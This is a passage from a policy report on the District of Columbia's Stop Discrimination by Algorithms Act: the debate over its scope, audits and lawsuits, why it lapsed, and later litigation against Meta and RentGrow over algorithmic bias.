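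Castro's objections concerned everyday decisions, such as blocking a credit card charge, which he claimed would require a disclosure. This is plausible, because blocking a charge denies the customer credit, at least temporarily. The trade associations predicted that the bill would also limit the use of AI against fraud, leaving District cardholders with less protection than those in Maryland and Virginia. The bill prohibited fraud detection only if it discriminated, and it did not require a person to review every decision. But the number of disclosures could still have been very large, and an exception for routine fraud checks would have been reasonable.

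Castro's other example was an employer that rejects an applicant who lacks a required credential. The bill probably covered this if the employer used a machine-learning program to read résumés. If the software only looked for a ticked box, coverage depended on the meaning of "similar techniques", which the bill did not define.

The definition also posed a problem for supporters. Paul and colleagues, like EPIC, wanted the Council to address simple tools as well, and noted that decisions based on checklists can have widespread effects. But if the definition is broad enough to include a checklist, Castro is right about the missing credential, and a narrower one would leave out many of the tools that worried Upturn.

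Lewis described the harm done by a formula that doctors used to estimate how well a patient's kidneys worked. The formula automatically added points for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier than they were. This delayed treatment and kept some patients from getting transplants. All the insurers on the District's exchange had agreed to stop doctors in their networks from using race in the formula. Because the formula is ordinary arithmetic, the SDAA might not have covered it, and Lewis asked the Council to add clinical guidelines to the bill.

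The bill also only partly covered some of CDT's examples, such as software that monitors students' web browsing and systems that track warehouse workers' movements. Both may be unfair to disabled people, but the bill covered decisions about access to education or work, so it would have applied only where the monitoring led to something like an expulsion or a dismissal.

Castro feared that the bill would stop a coding course for women, or a religious college, from aiming advertisements at the people it wanted to reach. His concern was partly justified. The college might have been able to use the Human Rights Act's exception for religious organisations, but the coding course would probably have needed a formal affirmative action plan. Supporters argued that the bill should cover advertising because of bias in how platforms deliver it. When Upturn and academic researchers directed job advertisements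 on Facebook to all US users, the platform was more likely to show lumber jobs to white men and janitors' jobs to Black women.

### Who would audit, and who would see the results

The DC Chamber told businesses that they would have to pay outside experts to do these audits because no generally accepted guidelines for them existed. The bill did not require outside experts, so companies could have done the audits themselves. The Chamber may still have been right in practice, since a company without a statistician would probably have hired one.

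Castro called the audits "extraordinarily burdensome", and Woods expected companies to pass the cost on to consumers. Racine replied that companies already auditing their algorithms welcomed the head start on their competitors. Neither side gave figures, so the Council could not tell whether the burden was large.

The lack of an agreed testing method was a more serious problem. Both sides wanted guidance on testing but disagreed about who should provide it. Richards wanted the Council to wait for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, which was developing testing practices for AI and had started with lending decisions. The Washington Lawyers' Committee wanted OAG to issue its own instructions. The federal guidance was voluntary, so it would not have required anyone to run a test, but OAG could have used it to write the instructions.

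Some critics accepted the idea of audits. AFC called independent evaluation "a key policy priority" but warned that the results are hard to interpret. Sayin thought audits could help if the Council narrowed the bill's scope.

EPIC wanted an independent auditor, but its own example suggests that independence is not enough. HireVue, which scores job candidates, announced that an independent audit had found its software free of bias. According to EPIC, HireVue significantly overstated the findings, and was able to partly because it didn't have to give them to a regulator. The SDAA would have required companies to report their audit results to OAG, which could then have checked the companies' public claims against them.

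Other supporters wanted more public disclosure. Paul and colleagues asked for a public version of the reports, because outside researchers had found many of the known problems, including those at Facebook. The Washington Lawyers' Committee proposed that companies declare whether the law covered them when registering or renewing their registration with the District's licensing department. OAG would then publish a list of companies that had filed reports, and civil rights groups could request the documents. This addition would have been fairly cheap, although companies could still have withheld trade secrets.

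### Lawsuits

Sayin objected that the Office of the Attorney General (OAG) would have both regulated and prosecuted companies. She asked where a business could challenge a penalty. OAG would have had to sue to obtain one, so a Superior Court judge would have decided whether to impose it. Her objection to the litigation fund is stronger, because keeping the penalties would have given OAG a financial reason to sue.

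The two sides disagreed more sharply over whether individuals should have the right to sue. Castro predicted a "floodgate of frivolous lawsuits" and pointed to Illinois, where a law on biometric data such as fingerprints also lets individuals sue. He said the Illinois law had imposed substantial costs that companies passed on to consumers, but he gave no figures. EPIC answered that people who suffer individual harm deserve individual remedies. Paul and colleagues added that no single public agency can investigate and litigate every case.

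Both predictions could have come true, because the bill as drafted made it easier to sue over a missing notice than over discrimination. It treated every violation as an injury, so a company that failed to send a required disclosure to thousands of people would have faced thousands of possible claims, which is close to what Castro feared. A person who suspected disparate impact would have needed statistics that the company would have sent only to the Office of the Attorney General. The Washington Lawyers' Committee, which brings such cases, warned that this would make them difficult to pursue.

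## Why did the bill never reach a vote, and what has happened since?

Robert White's committee had to approve the bill before the full Council could vote on it. On 17 November 2022, eight weeks after the hearing, he announced that the committee would not hold a markup, the meeting at which it would have amended the bill and voted on it.

In his statement, *Councilmember Robert White Shares Path Forward for Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act*, White agreed with Racine about the problem. He wrote that there was "no question" that algorithms perpetuate discrimination, including against people who have been in prison, a group the bill did not protect. But he said there was too little time left in the Council Period to write a version that stopped harmful discrimination "without substantially disrupting" the useful work algorithms do across much of the economy. He promised to work with Racine,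 businesses and civil rights advocates to advance the bill in the first quarter of 2023.

White was short of time. Most bills need votes at two separate meetings, so the last chance for a first vote is the second-to-last meeting of the Council period (Gibson, 2026, *Packed Agenda Keeps Productive Council Burning the Midnight Oil*, Council website). In 2026 that meeting had taken place by 4 December. On a similar calendar in 2022, White would have had two or three weeks to agree on amendments with lenders, civil rights groups and OAG. The Council caused part of this shortage by waiting more than nine months to hold a hearing after it received the bill in December 2021.

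White's concern about disruption resembled business witnesses' testimony to his committee. He did not say which provisions worried him or propose changes to them.

### The 2023 version

Racine's term ended in January 2023, and Brian Schwalb succeeded him as attorney general. White reintroduced the bill on 2 February, with Anita Bonds, Janeese Lewis George, Charles Allen and Zachary Parker as the other sponsors. Mendelson had introduced the first version at Racine's request, but these five members introduced this one themselves. They were two short of a majority on the thirteen-member Council.

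The text they filed, which LegiScan reproduces, is almost identical to the 2021 bill, with the same size thresholds, ten protected traits and penalties. The findings still cite internet use "as of 2019", and section 7 still skips from subsection (b) to (d). The sponsors made none of the main changes that witnesses had requested, such as an exemption for banks and insurers, an exception for federal mortgage software or a requirement for independent auditors. They may have planned to make changes at the markup, where bills are usually amended, but the bill never reached that stage.

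The only clear difference in substance between the 2021 and 2023 bills looks like an accident. The 2021 bill allowed companies to use personal information to make algorithmic decisions as part of an affirmative action plan. In the 2023 bill, the words about making decisions appear at the end of the sentence, after a stray "(C)", leaving an exemption for using personal information "to s part of an affirmative action plan". Readers can guess what the sponsors meant, and a committee could easily have corrected the text, but Castro's example of a coding course for women would probably have needed this exemption.

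On 7 February the chairman referred the bill to two committees: Business and Economic Development, led by Kenyan McDuffie, and Judiciary and Public Safety, led by Brooke Pinto. A third committee, Public Works and Operations, could send comments. Neither McDuffie nor Pinto had sponsored the bill, and White could no longer schedule a markup himself, as he could have in 2022.

White reintroduced the bill within the first quarter of 2023, as promised, but it did not advance. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy lists its last action as a "Notice of Intent to Act" published in the D.C. Register on 10 February 2023, with no hearing, markup or vote afterward. Despite its name, this notice seems to be routine. According to PRIA's *Surveillance Pricing Prohibition Amendment Act of 2026*, the Register published the same kind of notice for that unrelated bill four days after its introduction.

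Neither committee seems to have explained why it did not act on the bill. The Council also left many other measures unfinished. LegiScan's *Washington D.C. Legislature* counts 2,487 measures in the 2023–2024 Council Period, 714 of which the Council did not complete. The SDAA had also lost its main advocate in government, and Schwalb does not seem to have made any public statement about the bill.

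### The ACLU's campaign

The American Civil Liberties Union of D.C. campaigned for the bill. Its undated appeal, *Landlords can't legally discriminate against you. But their algorithms can*, describes how Juan Luis Hernandez found an apartment he could afford near public transport. A report from RentGrow, a tenant-screening company, showed a criminal record in Texas, where he had never been, and an eviction in Nevada. Both records belonged to other people with his name.

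By the time Hernandez had corrected the report, the landlord had rented the apartment to someone else. He ran into similar errors with other screening tools and spent a year correcting them. His housing assistance expired before he could find a home.

His experience shows how much harm a screening error can do, but the SDAA might not have helped him much. The landlord would have had to tell him that he could submit corrections, which he did anyway. The bill set no deadline for dealing with corrections and did not require the landlord to hold the apartment in the meantime. The bill might not have covered the report if RentGrow's software only matched names.

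The ACLU of D.C. also wrongly claimed that "there are no laws protecting us from discrimination by AI". The DC Human Rights Act applies to discrimination whether or not a company uses an algorithm. The organisation had a stronger argument when it complained that residents do not know which landlords and employers use these systems, information the SDAA's notices would have provided.

### The lapse, and the search for a successor

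The second version lapsed at noon on 2 January 2025, when the next Council Period began, according to *Council Kicks off Legislative Prime Time as Year-end Deadline Looms* (Gibson, 2026). The bill tracker BillTrack50 gives the date as 31 December 2024, two days early.

Some trackers still listed the SDAA as active in 2026, perhaps because a bill lapses automatically, with no final Council action to record. Digital Policy Alert listed it as "under deliberation" in August, and PAI's *Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act* lists it as "Pending". PAI relies on an April 2026 note in which the law firm Epstein Becker & Green called the SDAA the most significant AI bill pending before the Council, more than a year after it had lapsed.

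The bill seems to have no successor in the current Council Period. Ungovr's *District of Columbia* (2026), an online guide to AI law, mentions a third version "targeted for the ongoing 26th Council", but gives no bill number for it and lists only the 2021 and 2023 bills. No successor appears in LegiScan's lists of the current period's most active, most viewed and most monitored bills, but those lists cover only about thirty of the period's 1,614 measures, so they cannot rule one out.

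A successor bill could hardly pass before the Council period ends on 2 January 2027, because the last regular meeting for first votes has already taken place. Gibson names many of the bills that received a first vote there, and none concerns algorithmic discrimination. The Council has until 15 December to finish its work, according to *Eviction reform, online casinos, and more on the D.C. Council's year-end agenda* (Koma, 2026). White's at-large seat is also changing hands. By late November, six people were running for it, and the local Democratic Party was choosing an interim replacement.

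Council members have introduced several narrower bills that deal with the same problems. Christina Henderson's bill on surveillance pricing would restrict companies' use of personal data to charge people different prices. According to PRIA, it had a hearing on 19 October 2026 and was still in committee afterwards. Another bill would make landlords accept a reusable tenant-screening report instead of ordering a new one for each application. That might have helped Hernandez, who could have corrected one report and reused it. A third would create a chief privacy officer and set rules for handling personal data. Any of these bills that has not had its first vote will almost certainly also lapse in January.

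### What protects residents without the bill

As of mid-2026, the District had no AI statute that applied to private companies, according to Ungovr. A mayoral order of 8 February 2024 binds District agencies, but not private landlords, lenders or employers. Before an agency starts using an AI tool, it must document how the tool meets standards that include safety, equity and human accountability. Agencies must also tell residents when they are communicating with a chatbot.

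Residents who believe that a company's algorithm discriminated against them have to rely on general laws. Two recent cases suggest that these laws are less limited than some of the SDAA's supporters feared.

In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta over college advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It alleges that Meta's software shows ads for public colleges disproportionately to white users and ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users. Advertisers help choose a target audience, but Meta alone decides who in that audience sees each ad, and the lawsuit concerns that decision. On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court allowed the case to proceed in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*.

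The District's Consumer Protection Procedures Act allows public interest organisations to sue on behalf of a group of consumers, so the Center did not need to find a Black user who knew that Meta had withheld an advertisement from her. Williams accepted "Black Facebook and Instagram users in the District" as such a group. A business can violate that Act by violating the Human Rights Act in its dealings with consumers, and the District had already won a case on this basis in 2020, against a company called Evolve. Allowing organisations to sue partly answers Racine's argument that victims cannot detect discrimination by algorithm, since an organisation with the right expertise can look for it on their behalf.

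Meta argued that the Center had not adequately alleged either intentional discrimination or disparate impact. Williams required the disparate impact claim to identify a specific practice and connect it to a difference between groups. She found that it did, because the Center alleged that Meta's delivery algorithm made Black users more likely to see certain advertisements. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying under the radar* notes that the intentional discrimination claim can also proceed.

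Williams also rejected Meta's defence under Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for content that others provide. She reasoned that the alleged harm came from how Meta's software distributed the advertisements, not from what the colleges had put in them. Here she followed a 2024 ruling by another judge in the District's own lawsuit against Meta.

At this stage a judge must assume that the Center's factual allegations are true, so the Center still has to prove its case. If it wins, that would mean the Human Rights Act already prohibits much of the discriminatory advertising that the SDAA was meant to ban.

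The other case concerns RentGrow, the company whose report contained the false records about Hernandez. The National Association of Consumer Advocates sued RentGrow and another company, Yardi Systems, on 1 October 2024. According to the D.C. Superior Court's *NACA v RentGrow MTD Denial Order* (2025), the association says the two companies screened tenants under a contract with the D.C. Housing Authority and alleges that RentGrow's reports contain serious errors and biases. EPIC, which represents the association, reports in *Judge Says DC Consumer Protection Law May Hold Tenant Screening Company Liable* (2025) that the court refused to dismiss the case on 21 November 2025.

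One gap that Paul and colleagues had identified was the uncertainty over whether civil rights laws apply to vendors. The association avoided that question by suing under consumer protection law. The ruling allows it to use discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, to learn how the screening works. But reaching that stage took nearly fourteen months, and the association will learn only about the companies it sued. The SDAA would have required every covered company to report to OAG each year without a lawsuit.

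OAG does not seem to have brought an algorithmic discrimination case under existing law, but it still enforces the Human Rights Act in housing. In February 2026 it sued the lender Red Oak Capital Holdings (D.C. Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Real Estate Lender for Illegal Housing Discrimination Scheme*). OAG alleges that Red Oak made loans to developers who promised to rent only to tenants with housing subsidies. This allegedly kept more than 300 rent-controlled apartments from people without subsidies, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

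In that case OAG could point to explicit promises by the developers. A lender whose model was biased by accident would have made no such promise, and OAG would need data on its decisions to find the bias. The SDAA's audits and reports were supposed to supply that data, and the two general laws have no equivalent.

### Guidance from the White House and New Jersey

Some of the bill's ideas also appeared in federal guidance. In October 2022, soon after the SDAA's hearing, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for automated systems. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General said that the Blueprint "incorporates much of" Racine's bill. Racine may well have influenced it, since he had attended a White House listening session on 8 September, where he called for federal action. But his office did not identify any part of the Blueprint that came from the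 bill. The Blueprint was not a law and gave District residents no new right to sue.

In January 2025, New Jersey Attorney General Matthew Platkin and the state's civil rights division instead published guidance on how existing civil rights law applies to algorithms and set up a Civil Rights Innovation Lab, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Platkin and Division on Civil Rights Announce New Guidance* (2025). This approach is close to what Castro had recommended to the DC Council. Officials can use guidance to warn companies that they are responsible for biased software, but not to create a new legal duty to audit that software or report the results.
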